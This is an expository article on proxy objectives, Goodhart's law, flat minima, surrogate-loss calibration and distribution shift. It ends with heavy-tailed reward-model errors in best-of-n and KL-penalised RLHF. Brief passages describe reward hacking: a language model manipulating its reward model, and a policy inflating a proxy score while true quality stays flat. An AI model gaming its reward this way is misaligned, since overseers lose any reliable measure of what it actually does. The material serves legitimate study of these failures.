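# Proxy objectives and flat minima: does smoothing the loss make learned systems robust to distribution shift?

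## What are proxy objectives, flat minima and distribution shift?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that designers train a machine-learning system to optimise in place of the target, which is what they want the system to achieve. A company that wants helpful answers from a chatbot cannot measure helpfulness directly, so it trains the chatbot to score well with a second model, which predicts the answer a person would prefer. A hospital that wants software to find tumours in next year's scans can only count mistakes on scans that doctors have already labelled. In both cases the proxy can improve while the target does not.

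Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It is one common reason a proxy objective and the goal it stands for diverge. A flat minimum is a setting of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) at which the training loss is low and stays low when the parameters change slightly. Researchers have argued since the 1990s that models at flat minima do better on examples outside their training data. Some now hope that flatness also protects against distribution shift and against systems that exploit flaws in their proxy objectives.

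### Loss, training and test data

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output lies from the right answer. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output on an input $x$ when the parameters have the values $\theta$, and $y$ for the correct label. Averaging the loss $L$ over $N$ training examples gives the empirical risk:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(f(x_i;\theta),y_i)$$

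The true risk is the expected loss over the whole distribution that the examples come from. Nobody has the whole distribution, so training minimizes the average loss over the examples instead.

It does so by gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha\, g_k$$

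Here $g_k$ is the gradient at step $k$ and $\alpha$ scales the step. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of perhaps 32 to 512 examples, so each step takes little compute but is noisy. The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the parameters, and training moves downhill on it.

A network can have a low training loss and still do poorly on new examples. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached 99.99% accuracy on the training photographs and 89.24% on test photographs held back from training. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, another of their networks reached 99.56% accuracy in training and 49.58% on the test photographs.

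Test examples come from the same source as the training examples, but deployment data may not. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that a benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score on it cannot show how the model will do once the distribution changes.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, split the shortfall of a trained model into three parts. Approximation error arises when no setting of the parameters can represent the best possible function. Optimisation error arises when training stops short of the lowest loss it could reach. Estimation error comes from having only a finite and often biased sample. They consider it the most consequential because it changes the objective, so training minimises a different function from the one that describes the world. All three arise even when the designers have chosen the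 right loss, which they rarely have. The training loss is therefore a proxy both for the loss on deployment data and for whatever the designers hoped the loss would capture.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in an economy tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular version runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (In that sentence "target" means the number people chase, which is the proxy.)

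*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four variants, building on Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) matches each variant to an example from language models. The proxy in that paper is a reward model, a network that scores answers by predicting human preferences.

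Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. If a reward model's score equals the true quality of an answer plus random error, then the top-scoring answer out of a thousand is partly good and partly lucky. Suppose that quality and error are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. Then the expected quality of an answer with score $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid\text{score}=m]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}\;m$$

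With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Garrabrant calls this variant the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the reward model's training data. A language model trained against that reward model will keep lengthening its answers far past the point where length helps, and its score will keep rising.

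Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the target but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long because information takes up space, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information. Garrabrant distinguishes this variant from the others by the fact that it disappears when one only selects answers that are already long, instead of making answers longer.

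Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with its own goal takes advantage of the choice of proxy. An example in machine learning is a language model that actively manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because they judged their 2022 models too weak to do it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's adversarial category is too broad to be of much use, and that regressional Goodhart does not resemble what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit. Under the assumptions of the formula above, noise makes the proxy overstate the target but never makes further optimisation harmful. The target falls only if there is some other mechanism or if the noise violates those assumptions. Still, the four categories help identify which failure a proposed remedy addresses, since a remedy for noise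 may do nothing for padding.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let $p(x)$ be how often each input $x$ occurs in the training data, and $p(y\mid x)$ the probability of label $y$ given $x$. In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

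Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, the relation between features and labels. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), it can occur when the classes depend on a frame of reference. For example, the same salary may count as "high income" in one country but not in another.

Spurious features, which predict the label in training but not in use, blur this division. Maier and colleagues cite a vision model that had learned to associate foliage with insects and could fail on insects photographed against other backgrounds. If we consider whole images, this is covariate shift, because the backgrounds change but the labelling rule does not, and a beetle on a tablecloth should still be labelled an insect. If we consider only the feature the model relied on, the relation between feature and label has changed, since foliage no longer predicts "insect". Whether a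 shift does damage therefore depends on what the model learned as well as on how the data changed.

The optimiser itself can also cause a shift. Gao and colleagues note that as training raises a language model's score from a reward model, its answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on. Nothing outside the system has changed, but the system has moved into states where nobody checked the proxy. This is extremal Goodhart, described as a change in the data. Deployment can have a similar effect, as when a recommender system changes what its users watch and is then trained on their viewing.

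Optimiser-induced shift should be treated separately because it tends towards the proxy's errors. An optimiser searches for high proxy scores, and many of the highest scores it finds will be high because the proxy is mistaken. Nightfall also changes the images a vision model receives, but it doesn't select them for being ones the model gets wrong. A model that remains accurate at nightfall, or when its inputs are randomly disturbed, may therefore still fail under a search for its errors.

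Theorists usually try to bound the error on new data by the error on old data plus some measure of the distance between the two datasets, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) does. In such work, the "source" domain is the old data and the "target" domain is the new data. This use of "target" is unrelated to the target that a proxy stands for.

### Three meanings of "smooth"

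Advice to make a learning problem smoother can refer to three different properties.

A smooth objective may be a differentiable substitute for a discrete one. The number of classification errors changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimise it. Designers therefore minimise a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A surrogate can rank models differently from the quantity it replaces. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, trained networks on squared error to predict whether the German stock index would rise or fall over a year. Their method typically got the direction right more often than a rival method, but its squared error was often worse because it made confident predictions and its few mistakes were large. They concluded that squared error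 was not a reasonable measure of success on that task.

A smooth loss may also be one that changes little when the parameters move. This is flatness, and its opposite is sharpness.

"Smooth" can also describe a model whose output changes little when its input changes slightly. For a system that acts, the corresponding property is a reward that changes little when the action changes slightly. If a trivial rewording of an answer doubles its score, the reward is not smooth in this sense, even if the reward model's training ended at a flat minimum of the loss.

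Researchers often present evidence for one of these properties as evidence for another, which is easy to do because the same terms are used for both. For instance, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) uses "loss landscape" and "sharpness" to describe how the loss changes with the input, and takes its measure of sharpness from work on how the loss changes with the parameters.

The borrowing is not baseless. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that the first layer of a network multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, $W$. A small change to the input therefore has an effect that a suitable change to $W$ could reproduce. This leads to an inequality between the two sensitivities of the output $f$:

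$$\|\nabla_x f\|\;\le\;\frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|$$

If changing the first-layer weights barely changes the output, changing the input cannot change it much either, provided that $\|W\|/\|x\|$ is modest. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) extends the result to networks with several outputs, and reports that a factor similar to $\|W\|/\|x\|$ makes the bound vary so much that sharpness and input sensitivity correlate positively in some experiments and negatively in others.

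Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, go further and argue that stability in the inputs induces stability in the parameters, and vice versa. They construct a ball of parameter changes that contains, for every input change up to a given size, a parameter change with the same effect on the output. The ball's radius grows with the network's maximum sensitivity to its inputs and shrinks as its minimum sensitivity to its parameters increases. This radius can be large, so a minimum that is flat only over a short distance may not guarantee stability under these input changes. A second gap in the argument is that the matching parameter change can differ between examples, whereas flatness normally describes the average loss over the training set under a single change applied to all examples.

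*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) uses three data points to show that the average gradient can be zero when the gradients for individual examples are not. All three points have the input 1. Two are labelled "1" and one is labelled "0", so the best a classifier can do is give label "1" a probability of two thirds. At that minimum, the average gradient is zero only because the gradients for the two "1" examples cancel the gradient for the "0" example. An earlier robustness certificate had assumed that the gradient was zero for each example separately, and had used flatness alone to bound how much a small input change could raise the loss. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a "1" example by 0.00232, more than 210 times what the certificate's formula allows.

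The omission also matters outside toy problems. Opazo took five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and nudged the features that feed the last layer in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For nudges of up to 0.3% of the features' size, the loss rose by more than the certificate's main flatness term in all 10,240 cases.

Smoothness in the inputs does not determine flatness either. In *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018), three networks of different sizes learned the same decision boundary and were equally insensitive to small input changes. But when the experimenters moved the weights in the direction that increases the loss, the larger networks took more steps before the loss visibly rose.

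### Where the idea of flat minima came from

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced flat minima in a 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and developed the idea in the 1997 article. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued that weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits than weights at a sharp one, and that a model that takes fewer bits to describe should overfit less. Nearly two decades later, Keskar and colleagues revived interest in the idea by comparing training on batches of 256 examples with training on batches of a tenth of the data. Both reached similar training accuracy, but on all six of their networks the large batches did worse on test data, by between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points, and ended at minima that were sharper by one to two orders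 of magnitude. They argued that noise in small batches pushes the parameters out of sharp minima. The link they found between sharpness and test accuracy was a correlation, and Dinh and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, soon objected that most definitions of flatness cannot directly explain generalisation in deep networks.

Keskar and colleagues measured success on held-out examples from the same collections as the training data. Shifted data raise a further difficulty, because a loss landscape depends on the dataset used to compute it. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on all of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on small fractions of it. In the landscape of a small fraction, the parameters learned from the full set sit at a sharp minimum, but they classify new digits far better than the flat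 minimum found by training on that fraction. Adding data reshaped the landscape and changed which minima counted as flat. A gap between proxy and target is even harder to detect from the loss landscape, which is computed only from the proxy. When does a flat minimum's stability under changes to the parameters imply stability under changes to the data, or fidelity to the target?

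## When does a smooth surrogate loss produce the behaviour it stands for?

Theorists know fairly exactly when minimising a differentiable surrogate loss also minimises the number of errors it replaces. In the simplest setting, there are two labels, +1 and −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of a score $f(x)$. Gradient descent cannot minimise the error count because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Searching without gradients is also hard. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) point out in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

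Surrogate losses depend on the margin $\alpha = y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. Common choices are the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$, which is cross-entropy for two labels, the hinge loss $\max(0,1-\alpha)$ and the exponential loss $e^{-\alpha}$. All three are convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards. If the score $f(x)$ is linear in the parameters, the total loss is convex too, and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Deep networks don't have this guarantee, but they still get a useful gradient.

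### Classification calibration

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out which surrogates lead to the right predictions. Take all the cases that share an input $x$, and let $\eta$ be the fraction with label +1. If the classifier gives them the score $\alpha$, their expected surrogate loss under a loss function $\phi$ is

$$C_\eta(\alpha)=\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

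Predicting the majority label gives the fewest errors. A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every probability $\eta$ of the positive label other than ½, restricting the score to zero or the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest achievable expected loss $C_\eta$. A convex loss is classification-calibrated if and only if its slope at $\alpha=0$ exists and is negative, which is true of the logistic, hinge and exponential losses.

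A convex, decreasing surrogate loss can fail to produce the behaviour it stands for. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $e^{-2\alpha}$ for $\alpha\le 0$ and $e^{-\alpha}$ for $\alpha>0$, where $\alpha$ is the label (+1 or −1) times the score. This loss has a kink at zero. If 60% of the labels at some input are +1, the expected loss is lowest at a score of exactly zero, so the score that minimizes it doesn't show which label is more common.

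Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of a classifier and $R^*$ the lowest error rate that any function could reach. Let $R_\phi(f)$ and $R_\phi^*$ be the same quantities for the surrogate. Then

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\;\le\;R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*$$

where $\psi$ is a function computed from the loss. For a calibrated loss, $\psi$ is zero only at zero, so driving the surrogate risk to its minimum drives the error rate to its minimum as well. This property is called consistency. It holds for every distribution of data if the loss is calibrated, and fails for some distribution if it is not.

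The shape of $\psi$ determines how tightly the excess surrogate risk bounds the excess error rate. The function $\psi(\theta)$ is $\theta$ for the hinge loss and $\theta^2$ for the squared hinge, which is smoother. A surrogate risk within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees an error rate within 0.01 of the best for the hinge, but only within 0.1, the square root of 0.01, for the squared hinge. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (2021) shows that no smooth loss with some curvature everywhere can guarantee better than this square root. With $n$ training examples, the excess surrogate risk typically shrinks like $1/n$ for a smooth loss and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a piecewise-linear one. The square root turns the smooth loss's $1/n$ into a $1/\sqrt{n}$ bound on the excess error rate, the same as for the piecewise-linear loss.

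Recent constructions avoid this cost. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) builds a convex, smooth surrogate with a linear bound for any discrete loss. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, give an explicit formula: a straight line for margins between −1 and 1, with smooth curves attached at both ends. Curvature near a margin of zero causes the square root, and the straight section has none. On CIFAR-10 with corrupted labels, their loss beat cross-entropy by 2.6%. (The curvature here is that of the loss as a function of the score, and is separate from flatness in the parameters.)

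These guarantees assume a model class that contains the best classifier, enough data to represent the whole distribution, and a distribution that stays the same.

### A model class that is too small

Suppose the classifier is the sign of $wx$, with a single parameter $w$. Three training points lie at $x=1$ with label +1, and one lies at $x=10$ with label −1. Any positive $w$ gets the three points right and makes one error in four. The total logistic loss and its slope are

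$$L(w)=3\log(1+e^{-w})+\log(1+e^{10w}),\qquad L'(w)=-\frac{3}{1+e^{w}}+\frac{10}{1+e^{-10w}}$$

At $w=0$ the slope is $-1.5+5=+3.5$. Because the loss is convex, a positive slope at zero means the minimum lies at a negative $w$, where the classifier gets three of the four points wrong. The minimum is at about $w=-0.16$, where the total loss is 2.51. At $w=0.1$ the loss is higher, at 3.25, although the classifier makes only one error. The distant point determines the sign of $w$ at the minimum because its score is ten times as large as the others for any given $w$, so misclassifying it raises the loss by more than misclassifying the other three does.

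The logistic loss is calibrated, so the failure comes from the model class. The best possible classifier predicts +1 at $x=1$ and −1 at $x=10$, but $wx$ has the same sign at both. More data from the same distribution would not fix this, but adding an intercept would. The sign of $5-x$ classifies all four points correctly, and multiplying that score by ever larger constants drives the logistic loss to zero.

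Ben-David and colleagues proved that for any convex loss, however small the error of the best linear classifier, there are data on which the classifier that minimises the surrogate has an error rate arbitrarily close to 100%. In a numerical version of their construction, 99% of the points lie 0.005 from zero, half on each side, with positive labels on the right and negative labels on the left. The other 1% lie at a distance of 1, half on each side, with the labels reversed. Classifying by the sign of $x$ is wrong on 1% of the points. But the slope of the expected loss at $w=0$ is $\phi'(0)\times(0.99\times0.005-0.01\times1)$, which is positive for a calibrated convex loss because both factors are negative. Training therefore gives a negative $w$, which misclassifies 99% of the points. An intercept does not help this time, because the data are symmetric.

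A wide margin limits the error that minimising a surrogate loss can cause. Suppose some linear classifier with weights of length at most $B$ has a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction $\nu$ of the data. Minimising the hinge loss then gives an error rate below $(B+1)\nu$, and no convex loss can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor of about two. The worst-case error rate for the exponential loss grows exponentially with $B$ until it reaches a constant. In the example above, the points near zero need $B=200$, so the hinge loss guarantees only an error rate below 201%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

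Models from a restricted class can approach the lowest error rate even when they cannot reach the lowest surrogate risk. In simulations in *Classification as Direction Recovery* (2022), they did so when the input features were uncorrelated but not when the features were correlated.

Newer theory includes the model class in the bound. An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound compares a classifier with the best member of its own class $\mathcal{H}$, and has the form

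$$R(f)-R^*_{\mathcal H}+M(\mathcal H)\;\le\;\Gamma\big(R_\phi(f)-R^*_{\phi,\mathcal H}+M_\phi(\mathcal H)\big)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. The minimizability gaps $M$ and $M_\phi$ are each the best average loss that a single member of the class can reach, minus the best average if a different member could be chosen for each input. In the four-point example, choosing $w$ separately at $x=1$ and $x=10$ could bring the logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the gap for this loss equals its minimum average, $2.51/4\approx0.63$. Even at the exact minimum of the surrogate, the right-hand side is $\Gamma(0.63)$, which is too large to rule out three errors in four. The bound holds, but it is informative only when the gap is small.

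### Too little data

The calibration inequality applies to expected losses over the whole distribution, but training minimises the average loss over a sample. These losses can differ widely, as they did for Keskar and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network. Calibration did not help there because the surrogate risk on new data was never near its minimum. Zhong (2025) similarly notes in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that consistency is an asymptotic property and guarantees nothing about an approximate minimiser learned from a finite sample.

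The amount of data needed depends partly on label noise. Inputs whose labels split almost evenly are the hardest, because a small error in the score can change the prediction. If $\eta$ stays at least a fixed distance from ½, even the smooth losses have a linear bound.

Enlarging the model class to satisfy the first assumption makes this one harder to satisfy, because a larger class usually needs more data. The usual solution is to let the class grow with the sample size. Ben-David and colleagues object that, without strong assumptions, this typically yields only a result that holds as the sample size goes to infinity.

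### A changed distribution

Both sides of the calibration inequality are averages over one distribution. Under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the labelling rule does not, a rich enough class still offers some protection, because a classifier that makes the best prediction at every input seen in training still does so when those inputs become more or less common. This protection does not extend to inputs that never occurred in training. For example, with an intercept, a classifier that switches sign at $x=2$ and one that switches at $x=9$ can both drive the four-point loss to zero, but they disagree about $x=5$.

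With a restricted model class, covariate shift can increase the error rate even on inputs seen in training. If the point at $x=10$ disappears after training, the error rate of the classifier with negative $w$ rises from 75% to 100%, whereas any positive $w$ would make no errors. Under concept shift, the best prediction for a given input changes, but a consistent surrogate still leads to the old one.

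A natural response is to train for the worst shift within some limit. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied a version in which an adversary reweights the training examples to raise the average loss, and the learner minimises the result. They found that this generally leads back to the classifier that is best for the original distribution. When the loss is the error count, every mistake adds the same amount to the loss, so the adversary just moves weight onto the mistakes, and a classifier with more ordinary errors also has more worst-case errors. Common calibrated surrogates also lead back to the original classifier, given the true distribution and an unrestricted class of classifiers. With finite data and two labels, the method amounts to ordinary training on a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.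 The result may be robust in surrogate loss without being robust in errors. Hu and colleagues proposed restricting the adversary using assumptions about the structure of the shift, which requires knowing something about the shift in advance.

Surrogates also cause trouble in tools for measuring shift. One tool trains a second model, the critic, to agree with a classifier on old data and disagree with it on new, unlabelled data. The largest possible difference between the two disagreement rates bounds the classifier's error on the new data. Disagreement is a count, so the critic is trained on a smooth surrogate. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that two existing surrogates are not consistent, because in some regions of the input space the critic that is best for the surrogate makes the wrong prediction. This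 matters for safety because a critic that misses the largest difference makes the error bound too low. Their replacement, which pairs cross-entropy with a new disagreement loss, found a larger difference in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested and detected harmful shifts more reliably. Their guarantee assumes an unrestricted class of critics. They did not attempt an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound because existing ones mostly cover linear models and one-layer networks, which are poor stand-ins for deep networks.

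### Surrogates for adversarial error

Calibration can also fail when the goal is more than a low error rate. Adversarial error, for example, counts a case as wrong if some change to the input of size at most $\varepsilon$ would make the prediction wrong. The usual surrogate is the largest value of a convex loss over those changes.

*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) showed that no convex loss is calibrated for adversarial error with linear models. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, extended the result to generalised linear models, which pass a weighted sum of the inputs through a non-decreasing function. They also showed that taking the largest value of a convex loss over the allowed changes to the input does not fix the problem, including for neural networks with one hidden layer.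 Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that no convex loss is calibrated even when the model can be any measurable function, so using a richer model does not solve the problem.

The trouble comes from inputs whose labels split evenly. For any convex loss,

$$\tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)\ge\phi(0)$$

so a score of zero is optimal there. In ordinary classification this is harmless, since either prediction is wrong half the time. Now suppose that both labels are spread evenly over the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Let the score be a tiny negative number at the centre and a tiny positive number everywhere else. As these numbers shrink, the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. But an adversary can move any positive case to the centre, and the negative cases are already misclassified almost everywhere. The adversarial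 error is 100%, while a classifier that always predicts the same label would be wrong only half the time.

The proposed replacements are non-convex and penalise scores near zero. Meunier and colleagues shift a sigmoid loss to one side, giving $1/(1+e^{\alpha-\tau})$ with $\tau>0$. When the labels split evenly, this loss is lowest at very large positive or negative scores, so training favours a classifier that predicts one label across the neighbourhood. The unshifted sigmoid fails because it gives every score the same average loss when the labels split evenly. Awasthi and colleagues use a ramp, which equals 1 for every wrong prediction and falls linearly to 0 as the margin grows to some width $\rho$.

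Calibration alone does not ensure consistency for adversarial error. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, for linear models, no continuous margin-based loss is consistent on every distribution. In one simulation, the best linear classifier had an adversarial error of 50.0%. The hinge, ramp and logistic losses gave about 52.6%, with decision boundaries roughly 37 degrees from the best one. In another simulation, zero adversarial error was possible, but four standard losses gave errors between 7.0% and 7.8%. A ramp loss whose minimum within the model class was also zero reached zero error.

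Meunier and colleagues proved that if zero adversarial error is possible, ordinary calibrated losses are consistent. Their theorem allows all measurable functions, so it is compatible with the second simulation, which allowed only linear ones. They also dispute how Awasthi and colleagues count errors, which treats a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels. That rule would make every convex loss inconsistent even without an adversary.

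Later work makes the negative results less alarming. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, a convex loss is consistent for a given distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest adversarial error is unique, in a suitable sense. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls the failures "rather atypical" and gives the first bounds on how fast adversarial error falls for the losses most used in practice. Frank builds on an earlier theorem by Frank and Niles-Weed, which shows that the shifted sigmoid is consistent for every distribution when the class of classifiers is unrestricted. In practice, Zhong's smooth adversarial losses beat TRADES, a well-known robust training method, on both ordinary and adversarial accuracy in every setting tested.

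### What the error count leaves out

A smooth surrogate makes optimisation tractable and, under the right conditions, leads to the classifier with the fewest errors. But the error count is itself a proxy, because it compares predictions with recorded labels, and calibration does not ensure that those labels match the target. If doctors mislabel 60% of scans showing some rare tumour, a calibrated loss with unlimited data will lead to the classifier with the fewest recorded errors, which repeats the doctors' mistake on all such scans.

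Errors can also matter unequally. The plain error count gives a missed tumour the same weight as a false alarm, and so does the classifier that minimises it. Designers can change the weights, but they can't derive them from the theory of surrogates. Learned reward models have the same limitation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) extends consistency bounds to learning from preferences, but such bounds concern agreement with the recorded preferences, whether or not the people who gave them preferred the better answer.

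## Why do proxies fail when they are optimised harder?

A proxy can track the target well in ordinary cases and still mislead an optimiser, because optimisers pick unusual cases. The simplest model of this is the one behind regressional Goodhart, in which an answer's proxy score $U$ is its true value $V$ plus an error $X$:

$$U=V+X$$

Selecting answers with high proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for error in the score. How much of each depends mostly on how often very large errors occur, and on whether they raise the scores of bad answers more than those of good ones.

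### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-$n$ sampling. A language model writes $n$ answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer.

Suppose quality and error are independent standard normal variables and $n=100$. The largest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the winner's expected score is $2.51\times\sqrt2\approx3.55$. Quality and error have equal variances, so on average half of the winner's score is quality, or about 1.77. Choosing by true quality would have given 2.51. The reward model overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two on average, but the winner's expected quality is still far above that of a typical answer, which is 0.

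Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of answers $\pi$ and the original one $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and its unit is the nat. Keeping only the answers in some subset gives a divergence of minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. Best-of-$n$ roughly keeps the top $1/n$ of answers, which would give $\ln n$, and the exact value is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. For $n=100$ this is $4.61-0.99\approx3.6$ nats. The divergence grows so slowly with $n$ that strong optimisation by this route takes many samples. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per question. In the normal model, the selected answer would then have an expected score of about 6.0 and an expected quality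 of about 3.0. More optimisation has diminishing returns in this model, but it never lowers expected quality.

### Heavy-tailed errors

That conclusion depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. As *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out, fewer than 1% of the normal draws that exceed 4 also exceed 5, so extreme values are disproportionately rare. A score of 10 is therefore $e^{25}$ times as likely to come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5 as from an average answer with an error of 10.

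A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail probability falls more slowly than any exponential. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score can be more likely to come from one enormous error than from a moderately large error combined with high quality. Suppose that quality is still standard normal, but that the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for $x\ge1$. Answers that score above 3 have an average quality of about 1.3. The average falls to 0.3 for answers that score above 10 and to 0.03 for those above 100, compared with 0 for answers picked at random.

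The general result assumes that $X$ and $V$ are independent, that $X$ is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense), and that the tail of $V$ is lighter by more than a linear factor. Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid U>t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

If the error's tail is instead lighter than exponential and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality grows without bound.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how the target changes as the proxy is optimised harder, for a target between 0 and 1. When the error is exponential, the target rises to a plateau. When the error follows a power law, the target rises, then drops sharply to its unoptimised average. The drop occurs because a bad answer needs a larger error to reach a given proxy score, and power-law errors that pass a higher threshold exceed it by more. Among the answers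 with the top scores, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

The effect of selecting harder on a proxy depends on how heavy the tail of its error is relative to the target's. If both follow power laws and the target's tail is heavier, the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring candidates. If the error's tail is much heavier, the proxy eventually becomes harmful, although in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples this happened only when selecting about one candidate in four million. In less favourable cases, a high overall correlation offers little protection. By their rule of thumb, even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

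If the target and the error are independent, selection never lowers the expected target below its unoptimised average, but it can if they are dependent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the target, but a thicker tail where the target is lower. Strong selection then drives the expected target to minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that dependence does not make selection harmful if the target and error are jointly normal and the target has the larger variance. But when an exponential target is combined with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where the target is small, the target falls to its minimum. In that example, the target falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so heavier tails are not always worse under dependence.

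### What a KL penalty leaves open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, or "policy", to raise a reward model's score. Designers commonly subtract a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Using a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the original model does not ensure that the reward model stays accurate when its errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with such errors, for any desired average score and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the score within the budget while its true quality stays close to the original model's.

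In the power-law example, answers that score above 10,000 have a probability of about one in a trillion under the original model. Suppose a new policy copies the original, except that it gives such answers one time in a thousand. The average score rises by about 15. If an event's probability goes from $q$ to a small but much larger $\alpha$, the KL divergence from the original is roughly $\alpha\ln(\alpha/q)$, which is 0.02 nats here. Quality barely changes, because 999 answers in a thousand come from the same distribution as before and the remaining one is of about average quality. Giving answers that score above a million one time in 100,000 produces the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With an error whose tail falls like $e^{-x}$, raising the average score by 10 in this way would require about 10 nats, however high the threshold.

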